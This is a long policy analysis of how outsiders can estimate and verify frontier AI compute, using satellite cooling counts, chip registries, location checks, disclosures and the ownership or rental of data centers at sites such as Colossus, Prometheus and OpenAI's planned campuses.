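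IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computers. The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The whole site needs more electricity than the computers alone. Epoch AI assumes by default that it needs 1.2 times as much at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times as much elsewhere.

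Counting cooling equipment from outside can show a data center's capacity very accurately. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to about 212 megawatts.

Most sites have no such permit to check against. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The errors can be much larger if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't be used on them.

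The database is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing in early December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites the size of Colossus are hard to miss, but a developer that spread its chips over many buildings of less than 100 megawatts each could easily go unnoticed.

### Colossus and Prometheus

The table gives the latest estimates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *Meta Prometheus*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip at its peak 8-bit speed. The range runs from the estimate divided by 1.4 to the estimate multiplied by 1.4.

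| Site | Estimate updated | IT power | Range | H100-equivalents | Forecast IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | June 2026 | 340 MW | 243–476 MW | 276,000 | no change |
| Colossus II | August 2026 | 946 MW | 676–1,324 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,531 MW in early 2027 |
| Prometheus | October 2026 | 471 MW | 336–659 MW | 536,000 | 1,022 MW in mid-2028 |

The uncertainty for the two Colossus sites is probably smaller than this range suggests, because Musk and SpaceX have disclosed chip counts. Colossus II has more computing power than any other site in the database, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, although an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses draws more electricity.

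Epoch AI has already used satellite images to correct one of Musk's claims. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus II had reached 1 gigawatt, but an image Epoch AI published showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. Epoch AI now estimates that the site's IT power was 239 megawatts that month. The site did not come close to a gigawatt until June.

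Prometheus is harder to measure because it mixes tents, leased halls and ordinary buildings, but Epoch AI identified several of the leased halls, including one owned by the data-center company QTS. On August 31, 2026, a drone with an infrared camera filmed six of Meta's tents. Four of them (67 percent) had warm roof vents, which closely matches the roughly 69 percent of the neighboring gas plant's capacity that was running. Infrared video can therefore show whether a building is in use, which a count of cooling units can't do because it measures only how much power the building could use.

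Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 676 megawatts by the end of November, once two gas plants were fully running. Such forecasts are less reliable than measurements of finished buildings. *AI data centers will need huge amounts of power*, a November 2025 post, repeats Epoch AI's forecast that Colossus II would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but the latest estimate is about a fifth lower. The post also gives a forecast of 5 million H100-equivalents for Meta's Hyperion at full capacity, in late 2027 or early 2028. Hyperion isn't among the five largest operating sites in the database, so most of that capacity isn't in use yet.

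### From 300 megawatts to a training run

Suppose an outsider knows only that Colossus 1 has 300 megawatts for its computers, and wants to know how large a model SpaceX or a tenant could train there. Epoch AI puts the site's first 100,000 H100s at 139 megawatts, or 1,390 watts each. The chip itself uses about half of that, and the rest goes to processors, memory, networking and other equipment. At that rate:

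300,000,000 watts ÷ 1,390 watts ≈ 216,000 chips

At the H100's 8-bit peak speed, all the chips together can perform:

216,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 operations per second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips reach 30 percent of their peak:

4.3 × 10^20 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.0 × 10^27 operations

That is ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. The chip count is also within 2 percent of the 220,000 that Anthropic announced, partly by luck, because two small errors roughly cancel. Colossus 1 isn't all H100s. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and similar H200s, and about 30,000 newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that each Blackwell chip needs about 2,070 watts. Anthropic also gave its power figure as "more than" 300 megawatts.

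The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|
| As above | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| Power is lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^27 |
| All the chips are Blackwell B200s | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| Chips reach 20 or 40 percent of peak speed | 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Only a tenth of the chips work on the run | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| All the chips run finished models for users | 0 |

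An analyst who assumes a site uses H100s when it actually uses B200s would overestimate the number of chips but underestimate the site's computing power. The same 300 megawatts would power only about 145,000 B200s, a third fewer than H100s, but each B200 is about two and a half times as fast.

If the 300 megawatts included cooling, only about 214 megawatts would reach the computers, enough for 154,000 H100s. Anthropic's chip count makes that unlikely. Cleanview found a 2025 utility document showing that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and had asked for another 150. This also adds up to 300, but it measures the grid supply to the whole site, so it only weakly confirms Anthropic's figure.

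If the errors in power, chip type and speed all skewed the estimate in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 operations. Even the lowest figure is nearly five times the California threshold, so an outsider can be confident that Colossus 1 could train a model above the threshold in 90 days. Photographs cannot show whether anyone did so, which depends on the last two rows of the table.

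### Which model, for whom and how safely

Epoch AI examined a satellite image of Colossus 1 from June 15, after Anthropic had taken over the site, and found no major changes since February apart from some solar panels. Epoch AI knew Anthropic was using the site because the companies had announced the deal. If SpaceX takes the chips back in 2027 and uses them for Grok, the site will probably look the same in satellite images then.

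Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus II (Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's own AI business) but does not estimate how much of it each one uses. It acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses the computers inside, because rental agreements are often secret.

Chips also give off heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. A continuous record of power use might help to tell these apart, but occasional images can't provide one. Neither would reveal how many parameters a model has, whether the developer has tested it for dangerous abilities, or who can copy its weights. To learn these things, a government needs documents, access to the company's systems, or someone who works there.

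Outside measurement is most useful for checking what a developer reports. A regulator could use it to reject a claim by Meta that its Prometheus site in Ohio had 100 megawatts of computers, but not to check a claim that Meta had used the site only for advertising.

### What chip sellers know

A seller knows the number and type of chips in an order, which satellite analysts have to infer. But there may be several companies between Nvidia and the developer. According to the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, Supermicro supplied half of the original Colossus racks and Dell the other half. Where SpaceX leases its chips, the formal buyer may be the Valor company. Nvidia probably knows the final user of an order this large, but a complete record might require data from all of these companies. When a developer designs its own chips, as Google does, no outside chip seller has such records.

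The US government does not automatically receive this information for domestic sales. An export license is permission to send a controlled item abroad or release controlled technology to a foreign person. Whether an exporter needs one depends largely on where the chips are going and who will use them. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, for example, requires licenses for chip sales to five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A shipment from an American warehouse to an American company in Memphis needs no license, so nobody has to file an application naming the buyer, the site and the number of chips.

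Sellers' records can also be wrong, and even an accurate record of who bought a chip may not show who has it a year later. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

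### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would keep those records current. The seller would report each chip's serial number, buyer and delivery address. Anyone who later resold, leased or moved the chip would have to update the entry, and inspectors could compare a sample of entries with the machines on site. The registry would need to name the operator as well as the legal owner. Otherwise, it would list the hundreds of thousands of chips that SpaceX leases only under the investment company that owns them.

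Location checks could make false entries harder to maintain. In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs its reply cryptographically so that another machine can't easily answer for it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if the reply comes back 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Timing replies to several servers can narrow down the area.

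*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends using location checks to enforce export controls, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. It proposes making one body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. But CSET warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than settle cases.

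These checks would help less with Meta and SpaceX, whose main sites are already public. Moving a chip 10 kilometers changes the signal's round trip by only about a tenth of a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. A ping could show that a chip was near Memphis and not in China, but it might not show which Colossus site the chip was in, and it wouldn't show whether the chip was training Grok.

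The chip count in a registry would be more useful than the location. A regulator could start with SpaceX's total and subtract the chips that tenants reported renting, which would show how many chips of each type were left for Grok. That would remove the main hardware errors from the calculation for Colossus 1. The regulator still wouldn't know how many operations SpaceX had used on any one model.

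### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether anyone had illegally diverted exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the official record copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In November 2026, lawmakers were still considering whether to include it in the annual defense bill, and they expected a final text in December. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 5.

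The committee's version applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), so it would not cover chips that stay at Colossus, Prometheus or Hyperion. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require the checks. The bill would also allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported advanced chip and its user. Rehman argues that this record should be mandatory.

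Even if Meta or SpaceX exported chips to its own site abroad, the check might be another report by the company on itself. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, ping-based checks, and periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still has all its chips and keeps them under secure control. Certification is reasonable for preventing smuggling, since Meta has little reason to lose its own chips, but it would be a much weaker check on how many chips Meta was using for training.

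The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support his account.

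On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. Customers can use the results in BIS audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, less than half the number in Colossus 1. The new requirement does not apply to SpaceX, Meta or American providers such as CoreWeave. Nvidia could also make the software a condition of sale for American customers, but its largest customers would probably resist, and no law requires Nvidia to do so.

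### What a seller could withhold

Nvidia could refuse a developer's next order and stop providing repairs, spare parts and software updates. Chips already installed would keep working, because the developer runs its software on its own machines and doesn't need Nvidia's approval for each job.

Losing the supplier would matter more over a longer period. Chips fail, and without replacements a cluster slowly shrinks. The developer would also fall behind competitors that were buying newer chips. A company that is still growing quickly would be hurt most. SpaceX needs a steady supply because Musk wanted more than a million chips at Colossus II by the end of 2026, well above the 440,000 in the company's published plans for the site through mid-year.

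Future chips could have a lock that stops them from running without regular authorization. A government could then stop an in-house training run by withholding authorization, much as a cloud provider can suspend a customer. But the chips already in Memphis and Ohio would not have the lock, and anyone who stole or forged the authorization could disable a competitor's cluster, or an entire country's. The Chip Security Act only asks Commerce to study stronger security mechanisms, and Commerce might not require them until about four years after passage.

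### What SpaceX told investors

The most detailed public figures on Colossus II come from SpaceX's prospectus. Epoch AI quotes its description of a first cluster with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts, a second with 110,000 GB300s and 220 megawatts, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. No AI law had required SpaceX to publish these figures or its contracts with Anthropic and Google.

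These figures deserve more weight than a post by Musk, because investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus. Epoch AI also found enough cooling at the site for about 850 megawatts and enough power generation for about 900, close to the 830 that SpaceX's figures add up to. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 million H100-equivalents uses SpaceX's chip counts, so only the cooling and power analysis is an independent check.

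SpaceX removed at least one revealing number from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before filing it publicly. It had submitted a draft confidentially on March 30. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, a draft that the data firm PitchBook reviewed put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. It is unclear why SpaceX removed the figure. It may not have wanted its tenants or competitors to know its costs, or it may have doubted that it could defend the number.

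Morningstar concludes that Anthropic's monthly fee of $1.25 billion would repay SpaceX's investment in AI infrastructure in less than a month. That is almost certainly wrong, because SpaceX's figure of $2.7 million per megawatt seems to leave out the chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, land, buildings and utilities cost $12 million per megawatt, and servers and networking cost another $26 million. SpaceX's figure is about a quarter of the $12 million, which matches the saving that Morningstar describes. With servers included, the two clusters would cost roughly $12 billion, or about ten months of Anthropic's fee. Anthropic's contract also covers Colossus 1, so the comparison counts revenue from both sites but the cost of only one.

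Overseers could have used the number to estimate capacity from construction spending. At Epoch AI's standard cost, $1 billion of construction supports about 83 megawatts of computers, compared with about 370 megawatts at SpaceX's cost. An outsider who applied the standard cost to SpaceX's budget could underestimate a new site's capacity by a factor of more than four.

Investors' needs determine what a public company has to disclose. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A contract worth $15 billion a year clearly meets that test, but a training run might not. Anthropic's original fee of $1.25 billion a month works out at $5.27 per chip-hour. At that price, a run of 10^26 operations, a tenth of what Colossus 1 could do in 90 days, would cost about $250 million. That is 1.3 percent of SpaceX's capital spending in the third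 quarter. SpaceX could include the cost in a general total without identifying the model or disclosing the number of operations or the safety tests.

This standard gives companies much discretion over what to disclose. Meta's quarterly results, for example, give no count of chips or megawatts. SpaceX had a reason to disclose more, since it was asking new investors to value it largely as an AI company, but it does not have to keep updating the chip count for each cluster.

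Private companies disclose far less than public ones. When they raise money from investors, they usually file only a short notice with the SEC, giving the amount and a few basic facts. xAI was private when it built Colossus 1, and outsiders estimated the site's size from permits, photographs and Musk's posts. If SpaceX had stayed private in 2026, outsiders would have had to do the same for Colossus II.

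## How many frontier developers will train on their own computers

Of the five American companies with the most computing for frontier AI, Google, Meta and SpaceX train mainly on chips they control, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. But OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own data centers, and SpaceX rents out clusters it built for Grok. So training in-house could become more common, while developers that rent no computing to outsiders become rarer.

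### Twelve developers

The table shows who controls the chips each developer trains on, and whether the developer rents chips from others or rents them out. Most of the evidence comes from Epoch AI's datasets and two of its newsletters, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The entry for Meta also draws on *Meta Compute* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026), a SemiAnalysis newsletter.

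| Developer | Controls the chips it trains on? | Rents from others? | Rents to others? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | mostly no | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | none known | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | mostly no, but has begun leasing chips directly | Amazon, Google, SpaceX, CoreWeave | none known | Epoch AI, August 2026 |
| Google | yes | SpaceX | yes | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
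| Microsoft | yes | neoclouds | yes | Epoch AI, early 2026 |
| Amazon | yes | unknown | yes | Epoch AI, early 2026 |
| Meta | mostly yes | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | planned; no signed customer known by late October | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, July 2026 |
| SpaceX's AI division | yes | Oracle until at least 2024; unknown since | Anthropic, Google, Reflection AI | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
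| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot | not researched | not researched | not researched | – |

The answers marked "Not researched" for these five companies are not necessarily secret, but Epoch AI's datasets would not supply them. The chip users dataset covers only American developers so far, and the chip owners dataset groups all Chinese buyers together. Any count based on these datasets therefore includes only American developers, even though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) treats the leading Chinese companies as part of the frontier.

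Microsoft and Amazon are also borderline cases. Both have teams building large models, but Epoch AI judges them much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. If Microsoft and Amazon don't count as frontier developers, three of the five American ones train mainly on their own computers. Of those three, only Meta has no known outside tenant. A year earlier, xAI had no known outside tenant either.

### Who owns the world's AI chips

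By the end of 2025, chip sellers had delivered computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of it, more than any other company, and Meta owned about 11 percent. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned just over a third, bringing the share of the five largest owners to 71 percent. The two Colossus sites held about 3 percent.

Epoch AI starts with chip sellers' revenue, uses average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, and then divides the chips among owners. It bases each Nvidia customer's share on analysts' estimates, which it checks against the customer's capital spending. Analysts' 2024 estimates put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue at about 11 percent, but Meta's spending grew so quickly in 2025 that Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13 percent.

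The five largest owners' share had risen from 63 percent in less than two years. It may not keep rising at that rate, because Nvidia reported that its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. Google could still raise the share with chips it designs itself. Revisions to the estimates may also account for part of any change. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's figures in April, put the share of the big American cloud companies at only "more than 60%".

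These figures count delivered chips, some of which weren't running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

Epoch AI may assign a cluster's chips to the technology company that uses them even when outside investors own part of the cluster. This suits questions about oversight, where control matters more than legal title, though it would be a flaw in a financial analysis. Epoch AI counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

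### Owning, leasing and renting

Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends mostly on how long a developer can keep the machines busy. Epoch AI's cost model puts a gigawatt of computers, including buildings and power equipment, at about $38 billion. Renting the same capacity from an ordinary provider costs very roughly $12.5 billion a year. That figure is based on estimates by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that SpaceX-style pricing is about $50 billion per gigawatt and that SpaceX's deal with Google is priced at four times what comparable providers charge.

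At those prices, three years of rent would cost about as much as construction. Renting the computers for five years would cost about $62 billion, so owning them would probably be cheaper even after paying for electricity, staff and interest. Renting for only 18 months would cost about $19 billion, half the cost of building.

Developers also want to control the design of their data centres. OpenAI's Sachin Katti said the company had learned lessons that "cut costs as well as make it faster to build", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*. Another reason is secrecy. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that having its own infrastructure protects intellectual property and avoids suppliers' markups. A developer that rents from Google or SpaceX shows a competitor how much computing it uses.

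The scarcity of AI chips strengthens the case for developers to own their computers. Hourly rental prices for the chips rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, according to Epoch AI. A developer with its own site doesn't have to compete for capacity each time a contract ends, and no provider can take the chips back on 90 days' notice.

The main advantage of renting is speed. Anthropic got more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 in the spring of 2026, while OpenAI's new site in Georgia won't receive power until 2028. Renting also makes it easier to change plans. The Next Web reports that OpenAI paused projects in Britain and Norway and declined to expand its main Texas campus as it tried to limit spending.

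A young company may also be unable to borrow enough to build its own data centers. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion data-center plan in November 2025. But investors later agreed to lend $34.5 billion just for the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, guaranteed most of that debt.

The guarantee made the loan cheaper. Epoch AI reports an interest rate of 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part, $24 billion, and 8.5 percent on the unguaranteed part. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. That figure overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because the guaranteed lenders are also first in line for repayment.

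This kind of financing gives developers an option between owning computers and renting a cloud service. A developer can lease chips from one company and space from another, then run the machines itself or hire an operator. This avoids most of the upfront cost and still gives the developer much of an owner's control. There may then be no company that could do what Egan and Heim asked of cloud providers.

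### Why owners begin to sell

A developer that builds ahead of its needs will sometimes have chips it can't use well. Colossus 1 mixes several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a single large training run the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones. SpaceX had a newer site for training Grok, so it could rent out Colossus 1 without stopping its own work.

The price may have been reason enough. At $50 billion a year per gigawatt, rent would cover the $38 billion construction cost in about nine months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Meta could earn $10 billion a year at that rate by renting out 200 megawatts. They write that they have never seen another deal as large and short as SpaceX's, which either side can end on 90 days' notice.

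They think few other companies could make such an offer. Neoclouds need multi-year contracts to get loans, so they can't let large customers leave after 90 days. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the money but see better long-term uses for their chips, which leaves Oracle and Meta. In July they expected Meta to announce a similar deal soon, but Meta doesn't appear to have signed a customer by late October, so they were too optimistic about at least the timing.

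Investors can also push a company to rent out its computers. In May, about a month before SpaceX sold shares to the public, IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) argued that outside customers could raise the company's valuation. Meta's shares fell in October when it raised its spending forecast and had no renters to share the cost.

The option to sell capacity may encourage companies to build more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of outside capacity in the first half of 2026. They expect Meta to rent out much more capacity if its own models disappoint. Most of Meta's new capacity now comes through other companies. Some are cloud providers with usage records, but others supply only buildings and power.

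### OpenAI's sites in Georgia and Ohio

OpenAI's plans show that a developer can have "its own data center" without it being clear who will run the computers. In July 2026, the company announced a 3.2-gigawatt site near Savannah, Georgia, which is to receive power in phases from 2028 to 2032 (Axios, *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, calls it the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself.

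OpenAI has not settled who will own or run the site. The Next Web reports that the full cost would exceed $30 billion and that OpenAI is looking for partners to help fund and build it. BTW Media reports that OpenAI still has to find an operator. If Oracle bought the servers and ran them for OpenAI, training there would be on rented computers, despite OpenAI's role in the design. If OpenAI leased the servers and ran them with its own staff, training would be in-house, even if investors owned everything on the site.

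The Ohio project is larger. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years at a former uranium plant. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a higher number because the site will have at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure, some of which must power cooling and other equipment.

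OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify who will own the chips or manage the servers. SB Energy could run a complete computing service and keep usage records, or it could run the buildings and leave the servers to OpenAI. Nvidia's financial support covers land, power and the building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, so it doesn't show which arrangement OpenAI will use. Constantin reports that the support includes guarantees of up to $105 billion. As a guarantor, Nvidia has good reason to ask whether OpenAI can pay its rent but little reason to ask what it is training.

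Neither site will make much difference before 2028. Until then, OpenAI will depend mainly on providers such as Oracle, which has agreed to supply 6 gigawatts, according to ConstructConnect. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio would be about 7 percent of the 12 gigawatts that Epoch AI uses as an illustrative total for OpenAI at the end of 2027.

That small share could still be enough for all of OpenAI's largest training runs. If the 800 megawatts powered Nvidia B200 chips running at the speeds assumed earlier for Colossus 1, the site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two days. OpenAI has said it wants the Ohio capacity partly for frontier training.

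### Anthropic's leased chips and buildings

Anthropic is closer to controlling its own computers, but it owns very few of them. It bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun totaled about $321.4 billion at the end of June, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). An overseer would therefore find almost none of Anthropic's data centers in its list of assets.

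Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts them at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure and reports that the plans include Anthropic's own data centers. Both figures are based on the same filing, so they probably count different contracts. Neither shows how much of the computing Anthropic will run itself.

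Its most advanced project uses five data centers with a combined 1.43 gigawatts for computers. At the Lake Mariner site, Epoch AI describes an arrangement with several companies:

- TeraWulf develops the buildings.
- Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic, along with deployment and operating services.
- A special-purpose company buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
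- Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent, and Broadcom guarantees most of the debt on the chips.

The special-purpose company knows which chips it bought, and TeraWulf probably knows how much power the site uses. A regulator could combine the two to estimate the most training that Anthropic could do there. Only Fluidstack might have usage records like a cloud provider's, depending on what its operating services include. It could check Anthropic's reports if it schedules jobs or monitors the servers, but if it only installs racks and replaces broken parts, Anthropic would be training in-house and no other company could observe it.

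Anthropic may be moving toward the second arrangement. Florida Statesman's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* describes Anthropic's plans to lease and operate its own data centers. In August, Anthropic announced a venture called Theseus Infrastructure with the investment firm Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the venture will own and operate the facilities and lease them to Anthropic. But a facility's operator may manage only its power and cooling, with no access to the servers.

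An internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about the same as the five new sites combined. But some forecasts have Anthropic reaching 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, much of it supplied by Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Even if all five sites were complete by then, they would supply only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing.

### Two separate trends

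SpaceX trained Grok in-house both before and after it began renting computing capacity to other companies. Once Anthropic moved into Colossus, SpaceX could check how much computing Anthropic used there, but no outside company gained a view of Grok's training. If OpenAI starts running its own servers in Georgia, by contrast, its existing providers will see a smaller share of its training, even if OpenAI rents spare chips to other developers.

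The number of American frontier developers that train mainly on computers they control, and rent none of them out, could also rise again. Meta and xAI were both in that position in 2025, and now only Meta is. OpenAI and Anthropic have no known computing tenants, so if both came to train mainly on computers they controlled, the number would rise from one to three, or to two if Meta signed its first tenant in the meantime.

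If the ordinary rental price halved, five years of rent would cost about $31 billion per gigawatt, less than the $38 billion construction cost. More developers would then rent, so providers could check more of their training. But some owners would stop looking for tenants because the income would no longer justify the trouble. Owners with idle chips might keep renting them out, since any price above the running cost would still earn them money.

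In-house training could also stop spreading if suppliers no longer guaranteed the loans, perhaps after a developer defaulted. OpenAI and Anthropic could still rent from the large cloud companies, which have more of their own money to spend.

SpaceX or Meta might keep their chips for themselves if their own models succeeded. Providers could check less training than they can now if SpaceX reclaimed Anthropic's capacity for Grok, but not if it rented the chips to another developer.

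### How much a provider could verify

Epoch AI's estimates of computing use at the end of 2025 are a rough starting point, though they include research and serving users as well as training.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | outside providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | parent company |
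| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | outside providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly parent company |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | own sites |

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48 percent of the five developers' total. This is roughly the share that an outside provider could have checked, ignoring the small amount that Meta rented. The estimate is very uncertain because Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. The share could be as low as 30 percent if every error favored the in-house developers, or as high as 64 percent if every error went the other way.

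Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026, and the world's to triple. The next table assumes that Google, Meta and SpaceX grow at the world rate, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario for the end of 2026 | Share with an outside provider |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic rent all their computing | 55% |
| They control a quarter of it themselves | 41% |
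| They control half of it themselves | 28% |
| They rent everything, and Meta rents half of its frontier computing | 62% |
| They rent everything, but SpaceX takes back the chips Anthropic rented in June | 53% |

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably be close to the first row at the end of 2026, because most of their own sites aren't ready. The second and third rows are a better guide to 2028 and later. SpaceX taking back its chips causes a fairly small drop, though it would be larger under the expanded October contract. How much computing OpenAI and Anthropic choose to control themselves matters much more.

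A new tenant for Meta or SpaceX doesn't by itself raise the share of computing done with outside providers. If Anthropic moved some of its work from Amazon to Meta, a different provider would hold the records, but the amount of computing done with outside providers would stay the same. The share would rise only if the tenant had previously used its own computers, or if the extra chips let it grow faster than the developers that train on their own.

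Growth could make these choices more important over several years. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total each year, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. Customer verification for these two companies would then cover most of the world's AI computing if they rented the chips, but very little if they controlled the chips themselves. Epoch AI calls this example naive, and sustaining that growth would require enormous increases in spending.

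The percentages would match the share of frontier training only if developers spread their training evenly across all their chips, which they don't need to do. Like SpaceX, OpenAI could train every new frontier model on a small part of its computing that no provider can see. Or it could train its largest models at an Oracle site, where Oracle would have records of the training.
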